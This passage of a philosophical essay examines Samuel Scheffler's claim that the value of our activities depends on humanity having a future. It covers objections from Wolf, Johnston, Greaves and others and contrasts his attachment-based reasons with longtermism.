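Susan Wolf draws the opposite lesson from Alvy's case. She agrees that our confidence in humanity's future greatly shapes how we understand our activities. But she argues that people facing extinction would still have time to "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), just as Alvy still has time and reason to do some useful homework. She expects the news to disorient us at first, but sees no good reason why we shouldn't eventually "snap out of it".

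In *Comments to Death and the Afterlife*, Wolf argues that many artists and scholars could carry on because they hope only to make a small contribution to their own generation. Caring for and comforting other people would also remain meaningful. She doesn't expect anyone to be happy, and thinks even dedicated hedonists might lose interest in their pleasures, but she believes people could still lead meaningful lives.

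She argues against the evaluative and justificatory theses. The attitudinal thesis could be true even if she is right, because people might remain discouraged when they should not. She is convincing about care and comfort, which the last generation would need as much as anyone, but less so about the cancer scientist, who could nurse patients but would have little reason to begin a fifty-year research programme. Scheffler told Philosophy Talk that meaningful lives would still be possible, so they disagree partly about how much value would remain.

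### Johnston's Ponzi scheme

Johnston thinks Scheffler's view might prove Alvy completely right. In the Boston Review, he starts from the claim that things can matter only if humanity has a future, and argues that some futures would not be enough. He would find it as demoralising for our descendants to become Mafia-like families fighting across the galaxy, or docile food for aliens, as for humanity to go extinct. He therefore finds it hard to accept the original claim without also accepting a stronger one, that people can live value-laden lives only if some of those who come after them do.

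The stronger claim implies that nobody has ever lived a value-laden life, since humanity will end one day. Nobody will come after the last generation, so its members can't live value-laden lives. Their parents' generation has successors, but none with value-laden lives, so it fails the condition too. The same reasoning rules out the grandparents' generation and every earlier one, back to the first human beings. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with the money of later ones and collapses when no new investors can be found. He thinks the conclusion is plainly false, and that we should therefore reject the stronger claim.

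A defender of Scheffler could keep the original claim without accepting the stronger one. If a generation needs only successors of some kind, the last generation's activities lose their value but its parents' activities don't. The defender would then have to say that the galactic Mafia would be good enough as successors.

A more promising reply is to deny that value is all or nothing. Suppose that a full life is worth 100, with 50 coming from things like friendship and comfort and the other 50 depending on the next generation. Each generation's lives are then worth 50 plus half the value of their successors' lives. The last generation's lives are worth 50, their parents' 75 and their grandparents' 87.5. Six generations before the end, the figure is over 99. The numbers are invented, but no generation's lives are worthless as long as some of their value is independent of the future. If none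 of it is, every generation's lives are worth zero, as in Johnston's argument. The same arithmetic offers an answer to Alvy, because a near end greatly reduces the value of people's lives and a distant one barely changes it.

This defence accepts much of what Johnston believes. He thinks the joy of eating, conversation, music or games is legitimate whether or not humanity has a future, and that helping people in distress now is valuable too. He also thinks that even in the last days, people can be thankful for what human life has been. In his view, such joy refutes both the original claim and the stronger one. It does refute the idea that nothing would matter without a future. But Johnston agrees that many of our long-term plans presuppose a future, so Scheffler can still say that much of what we now do would lose its value, though not that the very idea of things mattering depends on humanity's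 survival.

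## What reasons does this give us to protect humanity's future?

At the end of his *Times* essay, Scheffler accepts that we have obligations to protect future generations from climate change and nuclear proliferation, but adds that we have a further reason to act because we depend on those generations. In the second Berkeley lecture, he treats our power over future people as a source of "welcome opportunities" rather than burdensome duties, because it lets us protect something we depend on.

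This reason is limited. The infertility scenario suggests that we need people to exist after us, but climate change may make those people's lives much worse without preventing them from existing. A novelist who hopes for readers in 2150 can still have them even if they live behind sea walls and ration their water. Her dependence on them gives her a clear reason to want them to exist, but a weaker reason to want them to live well. In the Uehiro Lectures, Scheffler gave reasons that apply to both.

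### Difficulties with beneficence

The first lecture is about what Scheffler calls temporal parochialism. He thinks people in modern liberal societies have detailed ideas about many moral questions but, according to the University of Oxford's summary of his book, no developed ideas about the value of human continuity. Their fierce arguments about climate change show that they care about their successors. An essay in The New York Review of Books makes a similar point by drawing on T. S. Eliot, who complained in 1944 of a provincialism "of time" that failed to treat dead generations as fully real. People can also be provincial about the future if they fail to imagine those who will live in it.

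Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher whose work shaped this field, found a problem with the idea that ruining the climate is wrong because it violates future people's rights. If a country burns coal for another fifty years, this affects who meets whom and when they have children. After a few generations, the population will consist of people who would never have been born under a cleaner policy. As long as their lives are worth living, the coal hasn't made any of them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

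Beneficence avoids this problem because it requires us to bring about the better outcome, even if different people would live in each. But the outcomes may also contain different numbers of people, and philosophers disagree about how to compare a large population with a smaller, happier one. Scheffler told his Oxford audience that even if there were an agreed ranking, it wouldn't be clear why that ranking should move us. The New Statesman (2020) describes a dilemma in which rights can't explain why we must change course and beneficence doesn't convey how urgent the matter feels, and it treats Scheffler's proposal as a new way out of that dilemma.

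In *Why worry about future generations?*, Scheffler (2018) allows beneficence "a role to play", but holds that some of our strongest reasons to protect humanity's future come from our existing attachments.

### Four kinds of reason

Scheffler (2017), in *Reasons to Worry*, the online recording of his second lecture, distinguishes reasons of interest, love, valuation and reciprocity.

In the Berkeley lectures, Scheffler argues that many of our activities are worth more to us if humanity has a future. This gives us reasons of interest to protect that future. A philosopher, for example, wants to contribute to a discussion that others will continue, and would be less satisfied with filling a private diary.

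Reasons of love apply to people who love humanity. Someone who loves a person is distressed when that person is in danger, and Scheffler thinks many people would feel something similar if the human race were in danger. A visitor who is moved by handprints on a cave wall, made by people she knows nothing about, may have this kind of love without thinking of it as love.

Reasons of valuation come from valuing other things that would disappear with humanity, such as beautiful singing, intimate friendship and hilarious jokes. A man who has sung in a choir all his life may hope that people will still be singing in choirs long after his own has disbanded. He hopes for this because he values choral singing, not out of concern for the listeners' welfare or because his own singing would otherwise seem pointless.

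Reasons of reciprocity arise because we and our successors depend on each other. An engineer who strengthens a bridge against earthquakes protects the people who will cross it in eighty years, and they give her work much of its point. This reciprocity is unusual because they can't choose whether to help her. It also relies on the evaluative dependency thesis, which holds that the value of what we do depends on people actually living after us. If the engineer's work gets this value only from her belief that people will use the bridge, the future people themselves contribute nothing to it.

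Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher who has defended longtermism, reviewed the book and found it curious that Scheffler groups love with interest, and valuation with reciprocity. She thinks reciprocity adds to reasons of interest, and that love of humanity is a special case of valuing something. She is probably right, but she says herself that the classification matters little. It matters more whether any of these reasons would still have force without beneficence.

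### Conserving what we value

In the third lecture, Scheffler traces all four kinds of reason to what he calls a conservative disposition, a tendency to preserve the things we value. He draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought every sane person is biased in favour of valuable things that already exist. Suppose a town has a medieval hall worth 5 units of value. The town could build another hall worth 5 on an empty site, or demolish the old one and replace it with a hall worth 10. Both plans leave the town with 10 units, so someone who wants only to maximise value has no reason to prefer either. On Cohen's view, we have a reason to spare the medieval hall.

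Scheffler explains this bias through his account of valuing. A woman who values a rug that has been in her family for generations has reasons to look after it that don't apply to equally fine rugs in a shop. She can't be attached in the same way to a rug that nobody has woven yet. Scheffler can't see an alternative to this bias, which some philosophers might call an irrational preference for the status quo, because nobody can be as attached to friends they haven't made yet as to the friends they have.

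A disposition that applies directly only to things from the present and past can still be a basis for concern about the future. Humanity, singing and friendship already exist, and preserving them means making sure that they continue. It doesn't require keeping them as they are. Human beings have always invented new ways of living, so someone who wants to preserve humanity has reason to want people to keep doing so.

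Scheffler returns to attachment in his book *One Life to Lead* (2025). Thomas Nagel, who reviewed it in the London Review of Books in 2026, emphasises that we can recognise the value of any number of things but can't value them all, because valuing takes emotional investment. He concludes that Scheffler's idea of a good life rules out an impersonal commitment to maximising the overall good. He wishes Scheffler had said more about what kind of impartiality is compatible with strong attachments. The same question arises about longtermism, which usually counts the welfare of distant generations equally with our own.

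### The dispute with longtermism

The abstract that UMBC published for the 2025 lecture opens with Toby Ord's one in six estimate, from his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord put the risk from artificial intelligence not aligned with human values at about one in ten, more than half of the total.

In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) reviewed four of the main risks, including the two that Scheffler named in the *Times*, climate change and nuclear war. He thought the risk from climate change was falling, because of progress on emissions and a better understanding of how sensitive the climate is, but that the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia invaded Ukraine. He also noted that the Covid-19 pandemic had exposed weak institutions but had led to better vaccines, and that governments had begun to respond to public concern about advanced AI.

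Longtermists care about these risks largely because of how much humanity could still achieve. Ord (2020), in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, says he is inspired by how long we could last and how much of the cosmos we could explore. Greaves gives 10<sup>16</sup>, or ten thousand trillion, as a fairly conservative estimate of how many people will live if humanity avoids premature extinction. On the utilitarian assumption that everyone's welfare matters equally, she calculates that raising the chance of imminent extinction by 0.00001 per cent would be roughly as bad as wiping out 10 per cent of the population throughout the next century.

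One ten-millionth (0.00001 per cent) of 10<sup>16</sup> people is a billion. If we take the population of the next century to be about ten billion, 10 per cent of it is also a billion. The whole future therefore counts about a million times as much as the coming century. On this reckoning, a project that reduced the risk of extinction by one in a million would do as much good as saving ten billion people.

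Scheffler shares the longtermists' sense of urgency, but doesn't think it comes from the enormous amount of happiness at stake. According to TU Delft's *Samuel Scheffler visited the Delft Digital Ethics Centre*, he appealed instead to our "historical sensibilities" in his 2023 lecture. In his handbook chapter, Scheffler calls this a "historicist sensibility" and says we underappreciate it. We think of ourselves as having predecessors and successors, and this affects what we value. A teacher may see her work as passing on what her own teachers gave her, and hope that her pupils will do the same. He proposes that we aim for the chain of generations to continue indefinitely, in conditions in which people can flourish.

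Scheffler's aim differs from maximising welfare even when humanity survives. In one possible future, ten billion people at a time flourish on earth for a million years. In another, humanity spreads to other planets and a thousand times as many people live equally good lives. A longtermist who adds up welfare would consider the second future a thousand times better, and might accept large sacrifices now to make it more likely. The chain of generations continues in good conditions in both futures, so Scheffler's aim gives us no comparable reason to make those sacrifices.

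The two views agree about many of the larger risks. If there is a one in ten chance of an event that would kill eight billion people, the expected loss is 800 million lives, and we don't need to count future generations to want to prevent it. The two views disagree most about very small risks. A longtermist might fund a project with a one in a million chance of preventing extinction before a programme that would certainly save a million children from malaria. TU Delft reports that Scheffler objects to some of longtermism's priorities, and his objection matters most in cases like this.

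But Scheffler's view is less useful for deciding how much to spend. Greaves's calculation may give the wrong answer, but it gives us a way to compare a small reduction in the risk of extinction with a large reduction in malaria deaths. Scheffler says only that we have several reasons to protect humanity and several to do other things. He could reply that we make most serious decisions this way, since nobody calculates how much friendship a career is worth. But a government dividing up its budget would still need some idea of how strong these reasons are.

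### Do attachments give us reasons?

Greaves agrees that we should worry about future generations, but doubts that Scheffler has found a distinctively non-utilitarian explanation of why. She thinks his reasons of love and valuation mostly describe the fact that we already care. If he answers that we should worry because we love humanity, we can still ask why we should love it.

Scheffler's account of valuing offers a partial answer. Your friendship with someone gives you reasons to help her that strangers don't have, even though she is no more valuable than anyone else. The friendship affects what you ought to do, not just how you feel. If loving humanity is like this, it can give us reasons of its own to protect humanity's future. But someone who doesn't love humanity would lack those reasons. On Greaves's account, he should still care because billions of lives are at stake. To reach the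 same conclusion, Scheffler would need to appeal to beneficence, or to some value that humanity has independently of anyone's attachment.

Greaves is more critical of reasons of interest. If they mean that we should save future people so that our own lives feel more worthwhile, she finds it "grotesque" to give them much weight when the happiness of quadrillions is at stake. In the 2018 book, Scheffler rejects this reading. He says that we have an interest in future people's survival partly because they matter to us, and that they don't matter to us solely because we have that interest. Greaves finds this obscure and thinks that reasons of interest then add nothing to the other reasons.

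Someone whose closest friend is seriously ill may be frightened partly because his life would be empty without her. We wouldn't call this grotesque unless it was his only or main concern. It gives him a real reason to want her to recover, and he has that reason only because he cares about her for her own sake. But it would be a poor guide to how much medical care she should get. Reasons of interest may likewise add to our motivation to protect humanity without determining how much protection we owe future people.

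On motivation, Greaves partly agrees with Scheffler. She thinks showing people how much they already care about the future is likely to have some success in getting them to act. In the handbook chapter, Scheffler argues that solving problems such as climate change requires enough people to be strongly and stably motivated, and that a sense of moral obligation may not be reliable enough by itself. Greaves replies that utilitarians needn't rely only on duty or sympathy either, and can also welcome love of humanity and satisfaction in helping future people as motives. Both sides can therefore make the same appeals to the public. Whether these would persuade more people than talk of obligation is an empirical question.

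### Caring about the distant future

Attachments often weaken with distance. Most people care more about the world their grandchildren will live in than about the year 5000, whose inhabitants may not understand our music or jokes. If our reasons to protect humanity come from our attachments, those reasons may also weaken the further ahead we look.

In many cases this would do little harm, because each generation could protect the next few and leave the rest to them. It becomes a serious problem when only we can prevent the damage. Suppose a factory is about to release a chemical that nobody will be able to recover and that will make everyone infertile in 3,000 years. Our grandchildren and their grandchildren will be fine, but we would still seem to have a very strong reason to stop the release.

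In *On the survival of humanity*, the philosopher Johann Frick (2017) suggests that we have reason to keep humanity going because it has final value, which means that it is valuable for its own sake, and sustaining it is the appropriate response. This reason doesn't depend on how close we feel to the people affected. If humanity will still have this value in 3,000 years, we have a reason to stop the factory now. Frick contrasts this with the idea that we should maximise the number of happy lives, because his explanation doesn't require us to create as many people as possible.

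Scheffler could accept much of this. He wants the chain of generations to continue indefinitely, and in the 2018 book he recognises "attachment-independent" reasons for ensuring that it does. He could also say that someone who loves humanity wants it to survive and has no date in mind after which she would stop caring, much as a parent hopes a child will be well at ninety. Final value is still the safer basis for protecting very distant generations, because it doesn't require anyone to feel attached to them. But if Scheffler relies on it heavily, he loses some of the advantage of starting from what people already care about.

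### What has to survive?

In a footnote to the first Berkeley lecture, Scheffler considers whether the survivors have to be human. He imagines that human beings are about to disappear but that a new species of nonhuman persons will then appear. If this restored our confidence in what we do, the existence of persons might be what matters to us. Or we might want successors who share our values and continue our traditions, in which case their being human would be neither necessary nor enough.

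Scheffler thinks most of us hope that future generations will share our most important values, but also want human beings to survive even though their values will change in ways we wouldn't always welcome. He thinks a new species that replaced us might be some consolation, depending on what it was like and how its history was related to ours. But he doubts that we would find this as good as human survival, partly because we couldn't imagine ourselves at home in its world as we can in the world of our human successors. This is a fairly weak reason to prefer humans, since someone from the twelfth century might feel more at home among nonhuman persons who had kept her language and religion than among people in modern London.

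The philosopher R. Jay Wallace argues that people who love humanity love it as a species that has sustained a rich set of cultural and personal meanings throughout its history, so its biological survival would comfort them less if those meanings disappeared. Humanity in this sense could be lost even if every generation had healthy children. Wallace therefore sees some basis for concern about attempts to enhance human nature genetically, because much of what we find meaningful in sport or art depends on our biological limits. A marathon, for example, might seem pointless if every runner could keep going for ever.

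Others have tried to define the humanity that we love. According to *‘Humanity’*, a paper on extinction and value, most people don't think of humanity as simply all the human beings now alive, and treat it more like a corporate entity that is independent of its members. Andrea Sauchelli, a philosopher at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, defended a qualified version of Scheffler's claim in *Inquiry* in 2025. Sauchelli uses our reactions to several possible futures to argue that we care directly about humanity's survival and flourishing, and that we can properly call this concern love.

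Scheffler also writes that people who care about humanity's survival want the "causal and temporal chain of generations" to continue. Crocker (2021), who quotes this passage, doubts that the familiar causal links matter so much, and thinks we would and should still care if the links were very unfamiliar. Suppose everyone died, but five centuries later machines thawed human embryos and raised the children on our books and music. This would break the ordinary chain of parents and children, but many people would much prefer it to a future in which nobody came after us. They might still regret the break, since no living person would have handed anything on to those children.

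Wallace also argues that loving humanity in this way gives us no direct reason to care what happens to individual future people. Usually this makes little difference, because humanity can't flourish unless many of its members do. But he mentions Nietzsche's worry that a society that met everyone's basic needs might produce no great culture. In that case, a person guided only by love of human achievement might prefer a future with magnificent music and widespread poverty to a comfortable one without the music. To explain why that would be wrong, Scheffler needs to appeal to beneficence or justice as well as love.
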